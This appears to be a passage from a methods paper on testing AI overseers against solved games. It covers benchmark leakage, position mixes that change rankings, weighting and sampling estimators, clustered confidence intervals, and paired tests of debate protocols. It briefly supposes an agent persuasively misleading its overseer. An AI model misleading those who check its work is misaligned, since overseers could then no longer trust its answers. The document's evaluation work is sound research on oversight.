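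*Hubble* found less of this effect, with little or no improvement on questions the models hadn't seen. The difference may be due to how the models were trained. Spiesberger and colleagues used the questions, with worked solutions, at the end of training, while *Hubble* mixed the questions into billions of words of other text.

For a solved game, withholding half of the UCI file would therefore not be enough, because a model trained on the other half might become good at eight-ply positions in general. That skill is real, but the experimenter shouldn't expect it to extend to positions with 20 discs. The experimenter doesn't need a fixed secret set, because the oracle can label new positions immediately. The procedure for choosing positions can be published and new ones drawn for each test. If the overseer runs on a company's servers, fresh positions also prevent the company from collecting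 the test over time.

### Leakage to the overseer, the agent or both

One simple measure of the *capability gap* between agent and overseer is the agent's accuracy minus the overseer's accuracy without help, on the same positions. If a model remembers the answers to a share $\lambda$ of the test and would otherwise have accuracy $A$, its measured accuracy is

$$A' = \lambda + (1 - \lambda)A.$$

Suppose the agent would be 90% accurate and the overseer 60% if neither had memorized any positions' values. The table shows what happens when 40% of the test positions have published values.

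| Who remembers the published values | Agent | Overseer | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Overseer only | 90% | 76% | 14 points |
| Agent only | 94% | 60% | 34 points |
| Both | 94% | 76% | 18 points |
| Agent remembers all, overseer half | 94% | 68% | 26 points |

Leakage affects the overseer's score more than the agent's because the overseer makes more errors that remembered answers can correct. If only the overseer remembers the answers, the measured capability gap shrinks to less than half its true size. Someone who measured capability another way, such as by general ratings, would instead conclude that oversight works well across a wide gap. The agent would also struggle to mislead the overseer on remembered positions, however persuasive it was, which could make a poor oversight method look good.

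When only the agent remembers the published solutions, an overseer who always defers to it scores 94% instead of 90%, so checking the agent's answers looks less worthwhile than it would be on new positions. The agent may also give a correct answer it can't justify, which an overseer who examines the argument carefully might reject.

The last row may be the most realistic when the overseer and the agent are both language models, because the agent is usually larger. Silvestri and colleagues found that signs of exposure generally grew stronger with model size. The measured gap is then close to the true gap, but only by coincidence, because both accuracies are too high. Reporting each model's accuracy separately on positions with and without published values would reveal the problem.

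### Which sources are most exposed

A uniform draw from all Connect Four positions hardly ever picks an early one, so it almost entirely avoids the positions in opening databases. Sampling from complete games picks early positions much more often, whether the moves are random or come from self-play. If the experimenter keeps every position from each game, at least 9 in 43 (21%) have eight discs or fewer, and the share is higher when games end before the board is full.

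Training data can include positions from the beginning of a chess game and, in principle, from the end. Pleiss and colleagues simulated 50 games between strong engines and checked which positions were in Lichess's Masters database or had few enough pieces for the endgame tables. The share of positions covered was high at first, fell to its lowest around move 30 and rose again from about move 49. But the endgame tables are far too large to memorise, so the openings are the greater risk. Positions also recur across engine games. About 9% overlapped between games in Tang's matches between versions of Stockfish, which used no opening book.

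Hard positions are safe to use if the experimenter finds them with a solver, but those from a puzzle collection are risky because the collection also publishes the solutions. Selecting positions that a model gets wrong excludes most of those whose answers it has memorised, so at first the set is well protected against leakage into that model's training data. Another model may still have memorised some of the answers. Once somebody publishes the set, developers who want to fix those mistakes have a reason to train on it.

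## How the mix of positions changes the accuracy and the ranking of overseers

Leaving out openings to avoid leakage also changes the mix of positions in the test, and that alone can reverse the ranking of two overseers. In an invented example, two overseers say who wins in positions where wins and losses are equally common and there are no draws, so guessing scores 50%. The positions fall into three groups: openings with published values, shallow midgames (the result is a few moves away), and deep midgames (the result is many moves away).

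| Group | Overseer A | Overseer B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published openings | 95% | 75% | +20 points |
| Shallow midgames | 85% | 88% | −3 points |
| Deep midgames | 55% | 65% | −10 points |

The next table combines these figures in different proportions. The shares are for openings, shallow midgames and deep midgames, in that order.

| Mix | Shares | Overseer A | Overseer B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
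| Random legal positions | 0/90/10 | 82.0% | 85.7% | B |
| Self-play | 40/40/20 | 83.0% | 78.2% | A |
| Hard positions | 10/10/80 | 62.0% | 68.3% | B |
| Self-play without openings | 0/67/33 | 75.0% | 80.3% | B |

A's lead in any mix is the average of its leads in the three groups, weighted by their shares:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(A) - \mathrm{Acc}(B) = 20\,W_{\text{open}} - 3\,W_{\text{shallow}} - 10\,W_{\text{deep}}.$$

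Overseer A is better only at openings, so it scores higher overall only when they make up enough of the test. With two shallow midgames for every deep one, as in the self-play mix, the overseers tie when openings make up 21% of the test.

Whether it is right to remove the openings depends on why A is good at them. If A would have scored 75% on openings by judgment alone but remembered the published values of 80% of them, it would score $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.75 = 95\%$. Its lead in the self-play mix would then come entirely from memory, and removing the openings would correct the ranking. But if A understands openings better, removing them hides a strength that would matter in use. The scores in the table are the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require a test on openings without published values.

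An overseer's overall accuracy is a weighted average of its accuracy in each group of positions, so it always lies between the lowest and highest of those values. If one overseer is more accurate than another in every group, no mix of those groups can reverse their ranking, so it makes sense to compare overseers within each group before arguing about the right mix.

### How often real rankings change

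Several studies have changed the mix of questions in tests of language models. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) pooled questions from 54 benchmarks and repeatedly drew tests of 1,000 questions in four ways: at random, balanced by subject, and in the subject proportions of two popular benchmarks. It tested 15 models, and a model's accuracy varied between the four mixes by an average of 3.4 percentage points in English and 5.0 in Korean. In 29.5% of all pairs of models, the model that scored higher on science questions scored lower on questions about art and sports.

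*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) kept the questions the same and changed only their weights. Accuracy shifted by as much as 10%, and models moved by up to five places in a ranking of up to 14. The top of a ranking can be especially sensitive to the weights. *BenchScope* (2026) weighted six benchmarks at random 10,000 times, and the leading model changed in 38% of the trials.

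Other rankings changed less. In *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, leaving out one source of cases changed some scores by up to 13.5 points, but the best and worst models kept their ranks. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ranked 39 models on ten games and then tried six other ways of combining the results. Each reversed the order of only 20 to 31 of the 741 pairs of models.

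Two models can be close in a stable overall ranking and still differ greatly from game to game. In an early version of that ranking, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were nearly level, at 247 and 243 points. Opus won 54 of their 68 games of checkers, Four in a Row (a version of Connect Four), Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action, and drew one. Sol won all eight of their chess games and most of their poker matches. A ranking based only on board games would depend heavily on how much chess it included.

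These studies scored models on answering questions or playing games, not on overseeing, but they suggest that the mix matters most when two overseers are close overall but have different strengths. The effect may be larger in a solved game, where a uniform draw and a set of self-play games can share almost no positions.

### Moving from one mix to another

An experimenter who has tested each group separately can calculate the accuracy for any mix of those groups without asking the overseer anything more. If $\hat a_k$ is the overseer's accuracy on the $n_k$ positions tested in group $k$, and $W_k$ is the group's share of the target mix, the *stratified estimate* and its standard error are

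$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_W = \sum_k W_k\,\hat a_k, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_k W_k^2\,\frac{\hat a_k(1-\hat a_k)}{n_k}}.$$

Suppose overseer A judges 300 positions from each group and scores exactly 95%, 85% and 55%. The experimenter can use the same 900 answers to estimate its accuracy as 82.0% for the random-legal mix, 83.0% for self-play and 62.0% for hard positions, with standard errors of 1.9, 1.1 and 2.3 points.

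If only one mix matters, *Neyman allocation* can give a smaller standard error than equal groups with the same number of positions. It makes $n_k$ proportional to $W_k\sqrt{\hat a_k(1-\hat a_k)}$, which favours groups that make up much of the target and where the overseer's accuracy is near 50%. For the hard mix, it would put 786 of the 900 positions in the deep group and reduce the standard error from 2.3 points to 1.5. But with only 43 openings left, the standard error for the self-play mix would double to 2.2 points. Equal groups are therefore safer when readers may care about different mixes.

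*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) tested such methods on image classifiers. Grouping images by how likely the classifier was to be right gave the same precision with about a tenth of the labels on one dataset and about a fifth on another. It saved no labels on a third. In a solved game, the same methods would save human judgments instead of labels. The saving depends on how well the groups predict errors. In the invented example, sampling each group in proportion to its share of the self-play mix reduces the variance by only 15% compared with a simple random sample.

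The calculation also assumes that each group contains the same kind of positions in the test as in the target. A deep midgame from random play may be easier or harder than one from self-play, even if both are 30 moves from the end. An experimenter can check this by sampling positions for each group from both sources, as Boige and colleagues did. If the overseer's accuracy within a group differs between the sources, the group is too broad for a result from one source to be applied to the other.

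### Weighting individual positions

*Importance weighting* avoids this assumption if the experimenter knows the probability of drawing each position. Write $q(s)$ for the probability of position $s$ in the test and $p(s)$ for its probability in the target. If $c_i$ is 1 when the overseer is right on the $i$-th position and 0 when it is wrong,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,c_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)}.$$

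A position that is four times as common in the target as in the test counts four times. The estimate is right on average only if every position that can occur in the target could have been selected for the test. To estimate how often an agent fails, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, require only that the test could have drawn every case in which failure is possible. An experimenter rarely knows in advance where an overseer can't fail, so in practice every position in the target still needs some chance of being selected.

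The random-legal mix in the example contains no openings, so no weights can turn it into the self-play mix, which is 40% openings. From the midgames alone, the experimenter could conclude only that overseer A's accuracy on the self-play mix is between 45% (if it misjudges every opening) and 85% (if it misjudges none).

Even when the condition holds, uneven weights reduce precision. A common measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*,

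$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Suppose an experimenter has 1,000 positions in the self-play mix and wants to estimate an overseer's accuracy on the hard mix. Each of the 200 deep midgames gets a weight of 4, and each of the other 800 positions gets a weight of 0.25. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 3,250, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/3,250, or about 308. The estimate is therefore about as precise as one from 308 equally weighted positions.

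The loss can be far worse in real games. Only about one in 36,000 Connect Four positions has 14 discs or fewer. If these early boards made up 40% of the target mix, each early board in a uniform sample would get a weight of about 14,000, while every other position would get 0.6. If a sample of 1,500 positions contained one early board, its effective size would be little more than one.

Reweighting random play to match skilled play is harder still, and recording new skilled games is much easier. The exact probability that self-play reaches a given position is usually impractical to calculate. One can instead weight each whole game by multiplying, over all its moves, the ratio of the skilled player's probability of making the move to the random player's. But if the skilled player always makes the same move in a given position, and all seven columns stay open, only about one random game in $7^{20}$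 (80 million billion) will match the first 20 moves of the skilled player's self-play game.

### Why a set of failures doesn't give an error rate

Reweighting usually can't make positions from an adversarial search stand in for a random sample, because their selection probability $q(s)$ is unknown and is zero wherever the search never went. Weighting the failures by group shares doesn't help, because the search also determined which positions came from each group.

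Uesato and colleagues treat finding failures and estimating their frequency as two separate problems. For the second, they predict where failures are likely but leave the final selection to chance, with known probabilities. Adapted to an overseer, a version of their method has four steps:

1. Draw a candidate position from the target source.
2. Predict the chance $f$ that the overseer will misjudge it.
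3. Put the position to the overseer with probability $\sqrt{f}$, and otherwise skip it.
4. Count each error as $1/\sqrt{f}$ errors, and divide the total by the number of candidates drawn.

A position with a predicted error chance of 64% goes to the overseer 80% of the time, and an error on it counts as 1.25 errors. A position with a predicted error chance of 4% goes to the overseer 20% of the time, and an error on it counts as 5. The overseer therefore sees a larger share of hard positions than the target contains, but the weights correct for this. If the predictions are accurate, using the square root of the predicted error chance as the selection chance gives the most precise estimate for a given number of questions.

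Poor predictions don't bias the result as long as $f$ is never zero, but they can make it very imprecise. If the predictor puts the chance of error at 0.01%, the overseer sees such a position only 1% of the time, and a single error there counts as 100 errors.

Uesato and colleagues trained their predictor on earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often but in similar ways. One of their agents controlled a simulated human body and fell about once in 110,000 attempts. The predictor cut the number of attempts needed to find a fall by a factor of about 3,100. An experimenter could similarly train a predictor on a weaker overseer's mistakes. The method helps most when errors are rare, as they may be for a strong overseer on easy positions. When an overseer misjudges 15% of positions, a random sample works almost as well.

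### Confidence intervals when positions share a game

For $n$ independent positions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual 95% confidence interval,

$$\hat a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n}}.$$

With 1,000 positions and an accuracy of 83%, the margin is 2.3 points. But an overseer's results on positions from the same game are correlated, which makes the true margin wider. If each game supplies $m$ positions, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the overseer's results on two positions from the same game, the variance grows by the *design effect*,

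$$1 + (m - 1)\rho.$$

Suppose the 1,000 positions come from 50 games, 20 from each, and $\rho = 0.1$. The design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$, so the 1,000 positions give as much information as about 345 independent ones. The margin grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2.9} \approx 1.7$.

| How the experimenter gets 1,000 positions | Effective number | 95% interval around 83% |
|---|---|---|
| One from each of 1,000 games | 1,000 | 80.7% to 85.3% |
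| 20 from each of 50 games, ρ = 0.1 | 345 | 79.0% to 87.0% |
| 20 from each of 50 games, ρ = 0.5 | 95 | 75.4% to 90.6% |

Taking more positions from the same games soon stops helping. With $\rho = 0.1$, the effective number of positions from 50 games cannot exceed 500, however long the games are.

A $\rho$ of 0.1 may be too low. Miller compared the naive standard error with a *clustered* standard error, which allows for related questions, on three language tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times as large. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, and 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. If the groups of related questions in each test were the same size, these ratios would imply a $\rho$ of about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The value for an overseer will depend on the game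 and on how far apart the positions are, so the experimenter should estimate it from the overseer's answers.

Real games supply unequal numbers of positions, and one game can contribute to several groups. Resampling whole games is the simplest way to handle both. The experimenter draws 50 games with replacement from the original 50, recalculates the weighted accuracy, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases, in the same way. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for clustered and paired comparisons.

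### Mirror images and repeated answers

An overseer's answers to a Connect Four position and its mirror image are also correlated, so the two belong in the same cluster. Boige and colleagues' networks evaluate both versions of a board and average the results, so they always give a position and its reflection the same value. For an overseer built this way, 500 positions and their reflections count as only 500 observations. If another overseer answers the two versions differently, the experimenter can average the two scores and treat the pair as one position, weighted by how often either version occurred.

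Treating copies as separate results makes a test look more precise than it is. When Plomecka and colleagues counted each game between teams of two as four results, one for every pair of opponents, the average confidence interval in their ranking shrank from 13.8 rating points to 12.7, although the number of games had not changed.

Clustering can also narrow an interval. In bargaining and poker, the same study had models play each deal from both sides. Grouping the two games from each deal narrowed the intervals by 10 to 12%, because an advantage from the deal helped each model once. Similarly, asking about two moves in both orders cancels out an overseer's preference for the move shown first. When Kenton and colleagues presented questions in both orders, the variance of average accuracy fell slightly.

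A language model may also answer the same position differently each time. If $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is the variance between positions in the overseer's chance of being right, and $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the average variance of its answers on a single position, then asking about each of $n$ positions $K$ times gives

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \overline{\sigma^2}/K}{n}.$$

Repetition reduces only the second term. In the earlier example, with error rates of 10% on 900 positions and 60% on another 100, the two terms are 0.0225 and 0.105. Asking about each position five times reduces the variance by 66%, while asking once about five times as many positions reduces it by 80%. New positions are therefore usually a better use of the overseer's time. Repetition is more useful where positions are scarce, as in the first few moves.

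### Comparing oversight protocols

An *oversight protocol* is a procedure for helping the overseer decide, such as a debate between two advisers or a conversation with one. To find out whether a protocol helps, the experimenter should use the same positions with and without it. Suppose an overseer scores 79% alone and 82% after a debate, on 1,000 independent positions. Write $g$ for the share of positions it gets right only with the debate and $l$ for the share it gets right only without. The gain is $g - l$, with standard error

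$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{g + l - (g-l)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose an overseer judges the same 1,000 positions in both conditions, and the debate turns 6.5% of the answers from wrong to right and 3.5% from right to wrong. The gain is 3.0 points with a margin of error of 2.0, so it is probably real. With a different set of 1,000 positions for each condition, the margin would be 3.5 points and the same gain could be due to chance. Matching the precision of the paired design would then take more than three times as many positions in each condition.

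Miller recommends paired comparisons even between unrelated models, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. If several positions come from the same game, the experimenter can calculate the gain for each position and then resample whole games.

This design is harder to use with human overseers, because someone who has already judged a position alone may remember it during the debate. One solution is to have each person judge half of the positions alone and the other half after a debate, and to swap the halves for other people, so that every position appears in both conditions but nobody sees it twice. The comparison is less precise than when the same overseer judges each position both ways, because people differ in skill.

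The measured gain also depends on how hard the positions are. Suppose debate raises overseer A's accuracy from 95% to 97% on openings, from 85% to 91% on shallow midgames, and from 55% to 56% on deep ones.

| Mix | Gain from debate | Positions needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Random legal positions | 5.5 points | about 250 |
| Self-play | 3.4 points | about 670 |
| Hard positions | 1.6 points | about 3,100 |

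(The last column assumes independent positions, that the debate changes 10% of the answers, and that the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level.)

On the openings, A can gain at most five percentage points because it is already right 95% of the time. A has much more room to improve on the deep midgames, but it is close to guessing there and may not understand the board well enough to tell a good argument from a bad one. A test made mostly of openings or mostly of deep midgames could therefore show almost no benefit from a protocol that works well on positions of intermediate difficulty.

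Kenton and colleagues' results fit this pattern only loosely. On text questions where the overseer had the same information as the debaters, their weakest overseer, Gemma 7B, did better alone than after a debate. GPT-3.5, a stronger overseer, did significantly better after a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. The strongest overseer, Gemini Pro 1.5, did worse after a debate, but it was the same model as the debaters. Its result is therefore more likely due to the debaters having no knowledge it lacked than to its having no room to improve.

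An experimenter who only wants to know whether there is an effect can concentrate on positions of intermediate difficulty. The experimenter should choose the difficulty range in a pilot on other positions, because selecting the positions an overseer has just got wrong guarantees some apparent improvement on the second attempt. The effect in that range will usually be larger than in actual use, so the experimenter should also estimate it for the mix of positions the overseer will face.

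### Matching the positions to the question

| Research question | Source of positions | What to report with the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| What share of legal positions does the overseer judge correctly? | Uniform draw from unfinished positions, with known probabilities at each ply | Accuracy by ply and game value, the weights, and the score from guessing |
| How often will the overseer be wrong about a particular agent's games? | That agent's recent games, with few positions from each | The agent's version and settings, the number of games, a clustered interval, and the score from deferring to the agent |
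| Which of two overseers is better? | A common pool from several agents' games, divided into groups | The paired difference in each group, and the mixes that would reverse the ranking |
| Where does the overseer stop being reliable? | Bands of difficulty with balanced game values | The difficulty measure, and accuracy with an interval in each band |
| Does an oversight protocol help? | The same positions with and without it, mostly of intermediate difficulty | Accuracy without help, the paired gain in each band, and the gain for the expected mix |
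| What kinds of mistake does the overseer make? | Adversarial selection | The number of questions asked, the starting points, the allowed changes, and the failures found by random selection; no error rate |
| Does the overseer rely on published solutions? | Equally hard positions with and without published values | Both accuracies, and the evidence that the two sets are equally hard |
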